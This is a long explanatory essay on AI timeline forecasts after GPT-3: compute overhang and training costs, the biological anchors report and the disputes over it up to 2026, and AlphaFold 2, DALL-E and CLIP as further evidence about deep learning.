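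Jones, a machine learning researcher in London, defined an overhang as a period in which people could build transformative AI but don't, because nobody has realised it is possible. When someone does realise, the AI they build is much more capable than anyone expected. Jones feared that the world was in such a period, and predicted that GPT-3 would trigger projects a hundred times larger at companies like Google and Facebook, with "timelines measured in months". Branwen made much the same argument about cost in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, but expected that most companies would not spend the money.

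### What GPT-3 cost

OpenAI did not publish the cost of training GPT-3. The most widely used estimate comes from Li, in *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, written for Lambda, a company that rents out computing power:

1. Training took 3.14 × 10²³ operations.
2. A V100, the Nvidia chip that OpenAI used, performs 28 trillion operations per second on Li's assumption. One chip would therefore need 1.12 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or 355 years.
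3. The lowest rental price Li could find was $1.50 per chip per hour, so 355 years cost a little over $4.6 million.

The speed is the least certain number in Li's estimate. The V100's special circuits for neural networks have a theoretical limit of 112 trillion operations per second, and Li in effect assumed that OpenAI would reach a quarter of that. Programs rarely get close to the limit. GPT-3's parameters alone fill 700 gigabytes at full precision, while the largest memory on a single chip was 48 gigabytes, so the developer has to split the model across many chips, which then spend time exchanging data. In the best case Li thought realistic for language models, the chips would run twice as fast as assumed and the cost would fall to about $2.3 million.

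Jones instead calculated the cost of buying chips and using them for a year. At $10,000 for a V100 that performs 30 trillion operations per second, a petaflop/s-day costs about $1,000. Jones's lower bound was $25, based on a $1,000 gaming card with a peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second. The table shows the cost of GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days, and of larger models, at these prices.

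| Assumption | Price per petaflop/s-day | GPT-3 | 100 times the compute | 1,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renting V100s (Li) | $1,300 | $4.7 million | $470 million | $4.7 billion |
| Buying V100s (Jones) | $1,000 | $3.6 million | $360 million | $3.6 billion |
| Buying gaming cards that always run at peak speed (Jones) | $25 | $91,000 | $9.1 million | $91 million |

The last row is not a realistic budget because it leaves out electricity and networking. Jones suspected that other bottlenecks prevented such efficiency, because otherwise someone would have built GPT-3 much sooner. At Finnveden's price, GPT-3 would cost $1.3 million, which is between the extremes.

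All these figures cover a single successful training run. Jones guessed that salaries added another $10 million. Experiments cost money too, but Branwen pointed out that OpenAI's earlier research on scaling had made it possible to train the full model only once.

### What companies and governments could pay

Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and development and another $20 billion on capital investment, which Jones rounded to $100 billion combined. A billion-dollar model would take 1% of that. Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, was raising $2 billion at a time for a product that Jones thought was much further from the market. Jones concluded that existing budgets could support models 100 to 1,000 times larger very soon, and priced the largest at $1 billion. That price is optimistic because it requires computing at about a quarter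 of the cost of the V100s in the table.

Branwen compared GPT-3 with big science. A model 100 times larger would cost up to 1% of the Manhattan Project, while the Large Hadron Collider, at more than $9 billion, had cost nearly 2,000 times as much as GPT-3. *The Scaling Hypothesis* suggests that the world could have built GPT-3 decades earlier if it had devoted enough of its computers and scientific budgets to it.

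Jones thought that if a model a thousand times larger was clearly better than people at a wide range of economic activities, investors would pay for more. Another factor of 1,000 would bring the price to $1 trillion, a share of the American economy comparable to that taken by the Apollo programme. If the model was not that capable, progress would probably slow to the pace at which chips became cheaper.

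### How bigger budgets bring the date forward

This argument could shorten a timeline without any change in the estimate of how much compute AGI needs. Branwen's figure for human-level prediction, 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute, can serve as an example. If the 2018 trend had continued, the largest projects would have reached it in 2027. But that much compute would have cost about $10 trillion in 2020, and if the cost halves every 16 months, it falls to about $1 billion only in 2038. The same calculation gives the wait for any target:

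years to wait = 1.33 × log₂(cost today / largest budget)

The table uses this formula with a starting cost of $11 trillion, which is 2.2 million times $5 million.

| Most that anyone will pay for one model | Year in which they can afford the target |
|---|---|
| $5 million | 2048 |
| $1 billion | 2038 |
| $100 billion | 2029 |

Every tenfold increase in the budget brings the date forward by 4.4 years, whatever the target. Someone who had expected budgets to stay near $5 million, but came to believe because of GPT-3 that a company would soon spend $5 billion, should have moved their date 13 years earlier.

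The size of this shift depends on how fast costs fall. Branwen treated the 16-month figure as including cheaper chips, but Hernandez and Brown, who produced it, had measured only improvements in methods on one image-recognition task. If better methods and cheaper chips together halved the cost every year, a tenfold larger budget would save only 3.3 years.

The shift also depends on what the forecaster already believed about spending. Someone who had extrapolated the trend OpenAI reported in 2018 had already assumed that budgets would grow fast, so had no reason to count that growth again. Cotra's biological anchors report made its assumption about spending explicit by projecting spending separately from the compute required.

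Some readers thought GPT-3 made a sudden jump less likely. In *Developmental Stages of GPTs*, orthonormal had remarked that it at least reduced the chance of an overhang, because a company that uses affordable compute now leaves less for a surprise later. Jones wrote the post in response, arguing that most of the overhang remained. Branwen later argued that GPT-3 had used up what an ordinary industrial research budget could buy, so the next hundredfold increase was possible but would need far more than the few million dollars OpenAI had spent on the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

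### Limits other than money

Jones also considered what might stop a company that was willing to pay:

- **Chips.** GPT-3 needed about $5 million worth of V100s, or 1% of Nvidia's quarterly sales to data centres. A single project 100 times larger would need the whole quarter's supply, and Nvidia could not expand production much within months.
- **Networking.** Connecting 500 chips is much easier than connecting 500,000. Jones expected that engineers could find a way, but that testing it might take more than a few months.
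- **Text.** Jones estimated that a model with 1,000 times the compute would need 10 trillion tokens. The world's 130 million books alone contain more words than that, so this seemed unlikely to be a barrier.
- **Length of input.** With GPT-3's design, the cost of handling longer passages grows with the square of their length, which puts whole novels out of reach.
- **Profit.** No patent protects a trained model. If several companies built similar ones, competition could push profits towards zero and discourage the investment.
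- **Running costs.** Jones estimated that GPT-3 could write 500 pages for a dollar. A model 1,000 times larger would cost $2 a page, still cheap compared with a human writer.

The first two limits weaken Jones's estimate of "months" more than the argument that an overhang existed. They suggest that even a determined company would have needed a year or more. The estimate for text was about a third of what the 2022 scaling rule would require, and a company that owns a book does not necessarily have its text in usable form.

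Branwen also pointed out that training a neural network takes vastly more computing power than running it, so whoever has enough chips to train a model can immediately run thousands of copies. If a larger model could do people's jobs, its owner could put it to work without waiting for more hardware.

### Whether anyone would spend the money

Companies that could afford far larger models would not necessarily build them. Branwen thought Google and DeepMind had the chips, the money and the people, but lacked "the courage of their convictions". He thought Google Brain, Google's AI laboratory, was too focused on products to gamble on an expensive theory. DeepMind, which Branwen believed held the weak scaling hypothesis, was unlikely to stake so much on one simple design. In his view, OpenAI had little to lose by betting on scale, because it had less money than DeepMind and could not win by DeepMind's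 methods.

Branwen also argued from history that affordable computing power can go unused for years. Around 1981, Peter Norvig, later Google's director of research, tried with fellow students to train a neural network on a real problem. They gave up after running it for a night and a day without success. Branwen estimated that the attempt used less computing than a 2020 chip does in a millisecond. Much larger machines existed long before neural networks succeeded, but their owners reserved them for work such as physics simulations. The breakthrough of 2012 came only once a graduate student could do it with two $500 graphics cards.

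Critics on LessWrong replied that companies did not need to believe in the scaling hypothesis to build larger models. Nvidia had trained one with 8.3 billion parameters almost as an afterthought, and Microsoft seemed to have built the 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG mainly to test its training software. Larger models worked better, so companies would keep building them for commercial reasons. On this view, OpenAI's conviction gave it a lead of a few years at most. Branwen answered that a few years could decide who built AGI first, and that they made up a large part of the time left before AGI on the shortest forecasts.

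Others doubted that Google had a use for GPT-3. One commenter on Jones's post thought it might be much more expensive than Gmail's existing text prediction without adding much value, and wondered how many people at Google could approve a $15 million project. Branwen suggested search and advertising, where even a small improvement would be worth billions. Jones thought that even with a 30% chance that Google was right to hold back, the other 70% would justify risking a billion dollars.

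### The large language models of 2021

At first the evidence supported Branwen's view. On 26 October 2020, five months after the GPT-3 paper, Branwen counted no other model even as large as Turing-NLG. Branwen excluded mixture-of-experts models such as Google's GShard, which had 600 billion parameters but used only a small fraction of them for each token, and thought such models probably learned less than their size suggested. Google's Switch Transformer, announced in January 2021 with 1.6 trillion parameters, was also a mixture-of-experts model.

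Models that used all their parameters for every token caught up in 2021. Huawei announced PanGu-α in April and the Korean company Naver announced HyperCLOVA in May, each with about 200 billion parameters. Three more followed in the second half of the year. The last column of the table uses the rule of six operations per parameter per token.

| Model | Developer | Announced | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute relative to GPT-3 |
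|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs, an Israeli company | August 2021 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.0 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | October 2021 | 530 billion | 270 billion | 2.7 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.6 |

Jones's forecast of a hundredfold increase within months was clearly wrong. In a comment nine months after the post, Jones called it "pretty 'shrill'" and blamed the mistake on treating an extreme personal reaction to GPT-3 as typical. Jones knew of nobody else who had dropped everything after GPT-3 to work on AI safety. Jones still believed in the overhang, but had found it much harder than expected to persuade people with large budgets, and was "not unhappy about this". Jones saw a substantial chance of a tenfold increase within 18 months. Google's PaLM came close in April 2022, with about eight times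 GPT-3's compute.

Branwen was right that GPT-3 would not start an immediate race to models a hundred times larger, but wrong about DeepMind. DeepMind trained Gopher in November and December 2020, starting within weeks of Branwen's count, and kept the model private for a year. The lack of announcements in 2020 therefore misled anyone who took it as evidence that rivals were uninterested. By 2022 Branwen agreed that DeepMind and Google Brain had both "moved enormously towards scaling".

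The critics' prediction held up best. Companies built larger models in small steps, without publicly converting to the scaling hypothesis. These steps were too small to close the overhang, and spending in 2021 did not support a forecaster who had shortened a timeline by 13 years in the expectation of billion-dollar models.

### Spending by 2026

Outside estimates date the first models trained with a hundred times GPT-3's compute to 2023, about three years after Jones's post. In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some of the most capable, with less than 10²⁶ operations, a limit about 320 times GPT-3's compute. The forum user backslashN (2026) adds in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reinforcement learning, and a reply there cautions that the largest models may have used more. Leading models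 thus took years, instead of months, to reach the range that Jones thought affordable in 2020.

Total spending grew even more. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that in the third quarter of 2026 alone, computing power and infrastructure cost the company almost $10 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. This covers much more than training, since Anthropic also runs its models for customers. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, capital spending on AI across the industry is approaching $1 trillion, about ten times the combined budgets Jones had started from.

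Jones and Branwen were therefore right that companies could find the money, and companies eventually spent far more than the billion dollars that had seemed bold in 2020. But Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in models' abilities to better algorithms, so the models of 2026 do not show what GPT-3's design would have achieved with 320 times the compute.

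## Estimating the date from the brain's computing power: the biological anchors report

Jones and Branwen argued that companies could afford much larger models, but neither had a sound estimate of how much compute would be enough. In September 2020, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy tried to provide one in a long draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. She compared the compute needed to train transformative AI with "biological anchors", which are quantities from biology such as the number of operations a human brain performs on the way to adulthood. Her median date for transformative AI was about 2050.

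She counted AI as transformative only if using it wherever it was profitable would make the world economy grow about ten times faster, or by 20–30% a year. Karnofsky summarised the report for general readers in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) and called it the forecast he found most informative.

Cotra first estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020, and then estimated when a developer could afford that much. The only route she considered was training a single very large model. Researchers might find a cheaper route, so Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022) suggests treating her date as a "soft upper bound".

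### Brain, model size and training data

For four of the six anchors, Cotra used the formula

training compute = F × H × 1,700 × P^0.8

F is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second, which is the time it takes to process as much as a person does in one second (three or four words, for text). H is the effective horizon length, or how much thinking time passes before the model gets feedback on its performance on one training example. P is the number of parameters, and 1,700 × P^0.8 is the number of training examples.

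The human brain has about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses (connections between nerve cells), and each fires roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second. Cotra's central estimate for the whole brain was 10¹⁵ operations per second. She set F at 10¹⁶ because she expected 2020 designs to be somewhat less efficient than the brain.

She then worked out how many parameters such a model would have. Typical neural networks perform 1 to 100 operations per parameter each time they process an input, and a model working at human speed would process 0.1 to 10 inputs a second. She settled on about 30 operations per parameter per second from these ranges. That gives 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3 and slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

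The exponent of 0.8 came largely from Kaplan and colleagues' scaling laws. With this exponent, a model ten times larger needs about 6.3 times as many examples. For 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the formula gives 650 trillion examples.

### How long the model waits for feedback

The horizon length was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. GPT-3 gets feedback after every token, which takes a person about a third of a second to read. Cotra thought values from one second to several years were plausible for a transformative model.

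Cotra's argument for a long horizon starts from how inefficiently neural networks learn. GPT-3 was trained on about 3,000 years' worth of reading and was still less useful than a person in almost every job involving language. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft, trained on 400,000 years of play, while professional players train for a few years. A transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do, and Cotra doubted that researchers could write a learning method that good by hand. They would probably have to train a model until it developed its own. To compare how well two models learn a skill that takes months, researchers have to let both try for months. Evolution selected animals for their ability to learn over generations lasting months or years, so she took that length of time as a natural starting point for the horizon.

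There were also reasons to expect a shorter horizon. A person can reward a model immediately for behaviour that will bring benefits later, as parents do when they praise a child for doing homework. Developers could train a model on short steps of reasoning and chain them together to make decisions that take a long time. Skills learned over minutes might also carry over to tasks that take days.

The answer depends heavily on how much of the training has to involve long tasks. In one of Cotra's calculations, a fixed share of the examples teaches skills that take about a second, the same share of the remainder teaches skills that take ten times as long, and so on. The average horizon is 15 minutes if that share is 80%, and 4.4 years if it is 20%.

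Cotra also used the formula to explain why no model could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumed a horizon of one hour and a model between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with 3 billion parameters and 10¹¹ operations per second. Training would take about 2 × 10²⁵ operations and cost $200 million, so it was no surprise that nobody had done it. This answers one objection to the approach but only weakly supports it, since many other theories would also explain the failure.

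### The six anchors

Three of the anchors use the formula, each with a different horizon. The genome anchor also uses it, but sets the number of parameters equal to the number of bytes in the human genome. The other two count operations directly. The table lists all six in order of compute, with the weight Cotra gave to each.

| Anchor | Main assumption | Median compute (operations) | Compared with GPT-3 | Weight |
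|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much compute as a brain uses by age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 30,000 times | 5% |
| Short horizon | Feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 30 million times | 20% |
| Genome | 750 million parameters, horizon of years | 3 × 10³³ | 10 billion times | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 100 billion times | 30% |
| Long horizon | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 300 trillion times | 15% |
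| Evolution | All computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 300 quadrillion times | 10% |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that even the evolution anchor was too low, in which case she assumed transformative AI would not arrive this century.

The lifetime anchor is the simplest. In a billion seconds, or 32 years, a brain running at 10¹⁵ operations per second performs 10²⁴ operations, only about three times GPT-3's training compute. Cotra multiplied the brain's total by 1,000, because existing models already needed far more experience than a person gets in a lifetime and because people are born with evolved abilities. A further adjustment raised the median to 10²⁸ operations.

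Cotra made this last adjustment because, if a transformative model needed no more compute than AlphaStar, which cost about $1 million to train, some company would probably have built one already. She therefore ruled out anything below AlphaStar's 10²³ operations and gave less probability to anything below 10²⁷. Someone persuaded by Jones's overhang argument should discount the low estimates less than Cotra did.

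For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that the average ancestor had a nervous system about as large as that of a nematode, a tiny worm, and performed 10,000 operations a second. With 10²¹ of these animals alive at a time over 10¹⁶ seconds, the total is 10⁴¹ operations. She spent the least time on this anchor and mainly used it as a generous upper limit.

She was also sceptical of the genome anchor, partly because of the video game example. If a model needed only as many parameters as a mouse's genome has bytes, training it to learn video games would cost about $2 million, and someone would probably have done it already.

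### One anchor worked through

The medium-horizon anchor had the largest weight. Its central horizon is 8.8 hours, or about 31,600 seconds:

- **Training examples:** 1,700 × (3 × 10¹⁴)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10¹⁴
- **Operations per example:** 10¹⁶ × 31,600 ≈ 3.2 × 10²⁰
- **Total:** about 2 × 10³⁵ operations

Cotra's median for this anchor is 3 × 10³⁴, about seven times lower. She combined a range of values for each quantity, so her median doesn't have to equal the product of the central values. The next table compares the calculation with GPT-3.

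| | GPT-3 | Medium-horizon model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.75 × 10¹¹ | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 1,700 |
| Training examples | 3 × 10¹¹ | 6.5 × 10¹⁴ | 2,200 |
| Time per example | ⅓ second | 8.8 hours | 95,000 |

The wait for feedback accounts for more of the gap than either the model's size or the number of examples, and it has the least evidence behind it. Neuroscience can narrow down the brain's speed, and experiments can measure how much data models need, but in 2020 nobody had trained a model on tasks that took a working day.

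### From compute to a date

Cotra expected the largest training run of 2025 to cost about $1 billion and to use 4 × 10²⁶ operations. She assumed that spending would then double every two years, up to a limit of 1% of the largest economy's output. She also assumed that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years and level off after falling about a millionfold, and that better methods would halve the compute required every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor.

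For the medium-horizon anchor, with methods improving every two years, these trends add up to 1.4 doublings a year. Going from 4 × 10²⁶ to 3 × 10³⁴ operations takes about 26 doublings, or 19 years, so a developer could afford the model in about 2044. Cotra's limits on spending and on improvements in methods would make the date somewhat later.

At this pace, a tenfold error in the compute estimate moves the date by only 2.4 years. For example, under Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 correction, which calls for 20 training examples per parameter, the model would need about nine times as much data and compute, which moves the date back by a little over two years. Errors in the growth rates matter more because they build up every year.

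Epoch AI reports that the combined anchors give a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid false precision, and gave about 15% by 2036. More aggressive assumptions moved the median to 2040, and more conservative ones moved it to 2090. She thought the model's probabilities were probably too high for the next few years, when unexpected obstacles could cause delays, and too low for later decades, when researchers would have had time to find other routes. The model also left out events outside the field, such as regulation, that might halt research.

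Her estimate of a 15% chance by 2036 was only slightly higher than Karnofsky's "at least 10%" from 2016. On the chance of early arrival, the report mostly gave a detailed justification for a view Open Philanthropy already held.

### What GPT-3 could have changed

Cotra worked on the report from May 2019 to July 2020, so GPT-3 appeared only in the last two months. The economist David Roodman reviewed a draft in April 2020 and, according to *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, mainly criticized its "ecumenical" approach. In her announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Cotra said that she had written most of the report before July and had not fully taken in later feedback. Her median of 2050 therefore does not measure how much GPT-3 changed her forecast.

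GPT-3 gave some support to the scaling laws behind the data estimate, but it had no bearing on the brain's speed or the history of evolution. It could also have changed the weights on the different anchors. Several researchers told Cotra that learning to predict what comes next might account for most of the computation used in training, which would favour the short-horizon anchor. GPT-3 was the best example so far of how much a model could learn that way, though Cotra considered its few-shot learning weak evidence.

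The short-horizon anchor needs 10³¹ operations, and Cotra assumed that better methods would halve this requirement every three years. By the same arithmetic as before, a developer could afford the model in about 2037 instead of 2044, so even a complete change of mind about the horizon moves the date by only about seven years. Someone who moved their median by 20 years because of GPT-3 must also have changed their mind about something else, such as spending or the pace of research.

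### Kokotajlo's lower estimate

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo accepted the report's framework but not its numbers. In a review posted under *Draft report on AI timelines*, he called the report "the best thing that's ever been written about AI timelines". He likened it to a climate model, and other methods to extending a line through past temperatures.

He thought, however, that the compute requirement should be substantially lower and might fall faster than Cotra projected. In a thought experiment in March 2021, he asked what researchers could build in 2020 if they had a trillion times more computing power, and concluded that this would very probably be enough for transformative AI. He also wanted to forecast an earlier event, the point after which people could no longer change the outcome. He later recalled that when he put his own values into Cotra's spreadsheet, the median was about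 2030.

At Cotra's growth rates, a developer in 2030 could afford computation equivalent to about 5 × 10²⁸ operations with 2020 methods. A median of 2030 would therefore imply a requirement between the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, unless progress was also faster than she assumed.

Kokotajlo argued that the framework assumed very little. Someone who thought data would be the main obstacle, for example, could raise the compute requirement and replace the trend in methods with one for data collection. But a model that can accommodate almost any view is weak evidence for a particular date, as Yudkowsky later objected to Kokotajlo. If the same spreadsheet could give 2030 or 2050, he argued, its users must be starting from an intuition and looking for inputs to match. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people often fit models to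 what they already believe.

### Yudkowsky's objection to the method

In December 2021, Yudkowsky published a long critique, written partly as a dialogue, that rejected the method altogether. He considered it another version of the brain-based forecasts that people like Moravec had been making for decades. He argued that the compute a brain uses depends on how the brain works, and an AI that works differently could need far more or far less. He pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts.

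On this view, averaging several anchors does not help, because if none of them has a real connection to the compute that AI needs, their average has none either. Cotra's 10% for "none of the above" does not answer this objection, since it only covers the case in which all the anchors are too low.

Yudkowsky was reluctant to give his own date, but he thought 2050 was too late. He argued that if existing methods would take until then, many researchers would spend the intervening decades looking for better ones, and someone would probably find one.

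Karnofsky replied later that month that most of the critique was directed at assumptions the report did not make. Cotra had estimated when developers could afford to build transformative AI by training one enormous model with 2020 methods, but had not claimed that they would build it that way. Karnofsky thought her estimate was more useful for setting bounds on the date than for pinpointing it.

This answers part of the objection. If the report gives an approximate upper bound, Yudkowsky's argument about better methods is compatible with it and is a reason to expect AI before that bound. But Cotra had also adopted 2050 as her own median, with only modest adjustments for what the model left out, and his argument does count against using the number that way.

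His stronger claim, that brain comparisons carry no information, is harder to accept. GPT-3's training method had so far worked better at every larger scale, so it was reasonable to ask how much scale human abilities might take, and the brain is the only known system that has them. The comparison may still be off by many orders of magnitude, since Cotra's own anchors spanned thirteen orders of magnitude.

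### Cotra's revision in 2022

In August 2022, Cotra published new personal estimates.

| | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 15% chance by | 2036 | 2030 |
| Chance by 2036 | 15% | 35% |
| Median | about 2050 | about 2040 |

One reason was that she now had a more specific and somewhat lower threshold in mind. AI that could automate AI research might be enough, because it would quickly lead to the other capabilities. Much of that research is programming, which needs no robots and lets a developer check the results quickly. This part of the change came more from the new target than from news about how fast AI was progressing.

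She had also come to doubt her main 2020 argument for long horizons, which was that models would need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. If a developer can give a model an enormous number of short examples of programming, it may not matter that a person would need far fewer, and the anchors that require less computing power become more likely.

Two further reasons were that scaling had continued to work for two more years without a major failure and that some results had come faster than expected. She also gave more weight to feedback effects that the report had left out. Useful AI would attract more investment and would itself speed up research.

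The revision is better evidence of GPT-3's effect than the original report, though still indirect. By 2022 Cotra had also seen two years of later models, and no single model led her to move her median by ten years. At the report's growth rates, a ten-year shift corresponds to a 16,000-fold fall in the compute required.

A commenter said that if regulation delayed progress by 20 years, forecasts that left it out would all look bad in hindsight. He thought governments could slow AI down if they wanted to, because chip factories cost billions of dollars and are easy to find. Others replied that governments would probably act too late.

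### The disputes of 2025 and 2026

In a December 2025 argument over what Open Philanthropy had believed, Yudkowsky blamed the funder more than Cotra, because it had sponsored and cited the report. He challenged its staff to show that Open Philanthropy had given any real influence, before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, to people who expected AI within 30 years and thought AI had more than a 10% chance of destroying humanity.

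Staff replied that many of them had held such views and that most of the money for AI safety had gone to work aimed at those scenarios, where they thought it would do the most good. They also pointed to a later model of AI progress by their colleague Tom Davidson, which predicted earlier dates. The model came out in January 2023, but its basic argument was in a spreadsheet by December 2021. Yudkowsky answered that a funder who thinks danger is distant and pays for research "just in case" tends to get papers that do more harm than good. Much of the disagreement concerned private opinions and motives, which outsiders can do little to check.

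One participant defended the report by comparing it with other forecasts. Cotra had predicted training runs costing $1 billion by 2025. In 2022, a group of forecasters chosen for their good records expected the largest run to cost $35 million in 2024 and only $100 million even by 2030. Another commenter noted that Yudkowsky had bet in 2017, at even odds, that AI would kill everyone by 2030, so it was not obvious that his forecasts had held up better than hers.

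Two months later, the blogger Scott Alexander, who had described the original debate in *Biological Anchors* (2022), gave a more detailed account in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He concluded that Cotra had been right about most of the difficult questions, including the growth in spending, but wrong about how quickly methods would improve. She had expected training efficiency to rise by about 30% a year, but according to Epoch AI's data, it had roughly tripled every year. Effective compute, which accounts for both more compute and better methods, had grown 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold that Cotra and Davidson had assumed.

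Cotra had relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's finding that the computing power needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress than this, reasoning that researchers improve faster on a narrow test than on a broad goal. She also acknowledged that she had spent less time on this part of the report than on any other. Alexander explains that she should have assumed faster progress, because matching AlexNet had become an easy task with little room for improvement, while methods for the most advanced models were improving much faster.

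For the medium-horizon anchor, using Hernandez and Brown's rate without slowing it down would have moved the date from 2044 to 2041. Assuming a threefold improvement every year, with no upper limit, moves it to about 2036, or to the early 2030s if the faster progress starts in 2020. Alexander cites a recalculation of Davidson's model with Epoch AI's figures that gives 2030. He also found that the unusual anchors hardly affected the result, because the highest and lowest cancelled out.

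*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) rejects this defence. It argues that a process that took worms' nervous systems seriously as a guide to AI was unreliable, so even its more sensible-looking estimates deserved suspicion. A rough estimate works when each input is off by a factor of two, but not when one is unrelated to the answer. It also disputes Alexander's view that no new paradigm had appeared. From 2024, models improved greatly by using more compute to reason before answering, which Cotra's framework did not include. A commenter replied that this kind of reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, so it changed the long-run trend less than it seemed.

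Nothing had yet made the world economy grow by 20% a year, so both sides were comparing Cotra's forecast with newer forecasts. Alexander's claim that 2050 was about twenty years too late could also prove wrong, but the error in the rate of improvement does not depend on when transformative AI arrives.

One reader of Alexander's essay suspected that a correct rate would have made no difference, because the report's authors would have adjusted something else to keep a respectable date. Nobody can test this directly. Kokotajlo's median of 2030 shows that the spreadsheet could produce dates other than 2050, and that the answer depended heavily on who chose the inputs.

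## AlphaFold 2, DALL-E, CLIP and Codex as further evidence

GPT-3 showed what a large network could learn from text, but not whether the same approach would work elsewhere. Four more systems gave forecasters evidence on this between November 2020 and July 2021. OpenAI built DALL-E, CLIP and Codex by training large networks on pictures and computer code, and DeepMind built AlphaFold 2 to predict the shapes of proteins. All four used much less computing power than GPT-3, so they could show only how widely deep learning worked at scales that companies had already reached, not whether the scaling curves continued beyond GPT-3.

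### AlphaFold 2

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding that shape in a laboratory can take years. Every two years since 1994, the organisers of the CASP contest have tested how well programs can predict it from the amino acid sequence. They choose proteins whose structures experimenters have only just determined, or are still working on, and keep the answers secret until the teams have submitted their predictions. Because the answers can't have been in any program's training data, CASP is a cleaner test than the benchmarks used for GPT-3.

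The main score runs from 0 to 100 and is roughly the percentage of amino acids that a prediction places close to their correct positions. A score of about 90 is informally considered as good as an experiment. DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020) gives AlphaFold 2 a median of 92.4 across all proteins and 87.0 in the hardest category, which the first AlphaFold won in 2018 with about 59. AlphaFold 2 beat around 100 other teams, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind’s AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures*. *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* reports that it scored 244.0 in the assessors' ranking, while the next group scored 90.8. The protein researcher Mohammed AlQuraishi wrote in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* that it was like having 2020's image-recognition accuracy in 2012.

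Most of this gain came from a new design, which entirely replaced DeepMind's 2018 system. The network compares a protein with related ones, because positions that change together during evolution are often close together in the folded shape. It also keeps a record of every pair of amino acids and updates each pair using a third amino acid, since the distances between three points have to form a possible triangle. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 known structures, using the equivalent of 100 to 200 graphics chips for a few weeks. If that means three weeks, the total is 6 to 12 chip-years, compared with 355 in Li's estimate for GPT-3.

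AlphaFold 2 was therefore strong evidence for deep learning but weak evidence for the scaling hypothesis. If anything, it fits the weak version that Branwen attributed to DeepMind, in which researchers have to invent a different algorithm for each major ability. It mattered more to forecasters who expected AGI late because specialists considered AGI's component problems very hard. The biologist Venki Ramakrishnan said the advance had come "decades before many people in the field would have predicted". But protein folding suits machine learning unusually well because it has one right answer, many solved examples and an exact score, all of which most jobs lack.

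### DALL-E and CLIP

OpenAI announced DALL-E and CLIP together on 5 January 2021. DALL-E, a 12-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, draws pictures from written descriptions. To let it process pictures like text, a separate network turns each picture into a 32 × 32 grid of tokens from a vocabulary of 8,192, with each token describing a region of about 8 × 8 pixels. DALL-E takes a caption and then predicts the picture's 1,024 tokens one after another, as GPT-3 predicts words.

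OpenAI's first evidence of DALL-E's abilities was a set of sample pictures. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts DALL-E for generating images from text* describes pictures of a baby radish in a tutu walking a dog and a cube with the texture of a porcupine. Few such pictures can have existed before, so DALL-E must have combined things it had learned separately. In February, OpenAI reported that DALL-E was also competitive with earlier specialised systems, without any training on the datasets used in the tests.

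DALL-E gave the scaling hypothesis the most direct support of the four systems, because OpenAI had kept GPT-3's design and training objective and changed the data. Gwern Branwen listed it under "Scaling up" in his newsletter *January 2021 News*. Henighan and colleagues' scaling laws, published three months before DALL-E, had already covered images converted into tokens, as DALL-E's were, so it was less of a surprise to anyone who had read them.

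CLIP matches pictures with text. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million pictures with accompanying texts from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). At each training step, CLIP received 32,768 pictures and their texts and had to identify which belonged together, out of about a billion possible pairings. To classify a new picture, a user writes a description for each possible label, such as "a photo of a crane", and CLIP picks the closest match.

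On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, CLIP got 76.2% right without using any of the 1.28 million training examples. This matched ResNet-50, a well-known classifier trained on all of them. The best earlier attempt without those examples had reached 11.5%. CLIP's average error over 39 tests also fell along a straight line on logarithmic axes as compute grew 44-fold, although results on single tests were much more erratic.

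Radford and colleagues first tried a method closer to GPT-3's, training a network to predict the exact words of each caption. It learned to recognise ImageNet's categories a third as fast as a simpler model that predicted the words in no particular order. Switching from predicting words to matching whole texts with images made learning another four times faster. Scale helped CLIP, but so did this twelvefold gain in efficiency from choosing a better training task, and no one could have predicted that gain from the scaling laws.

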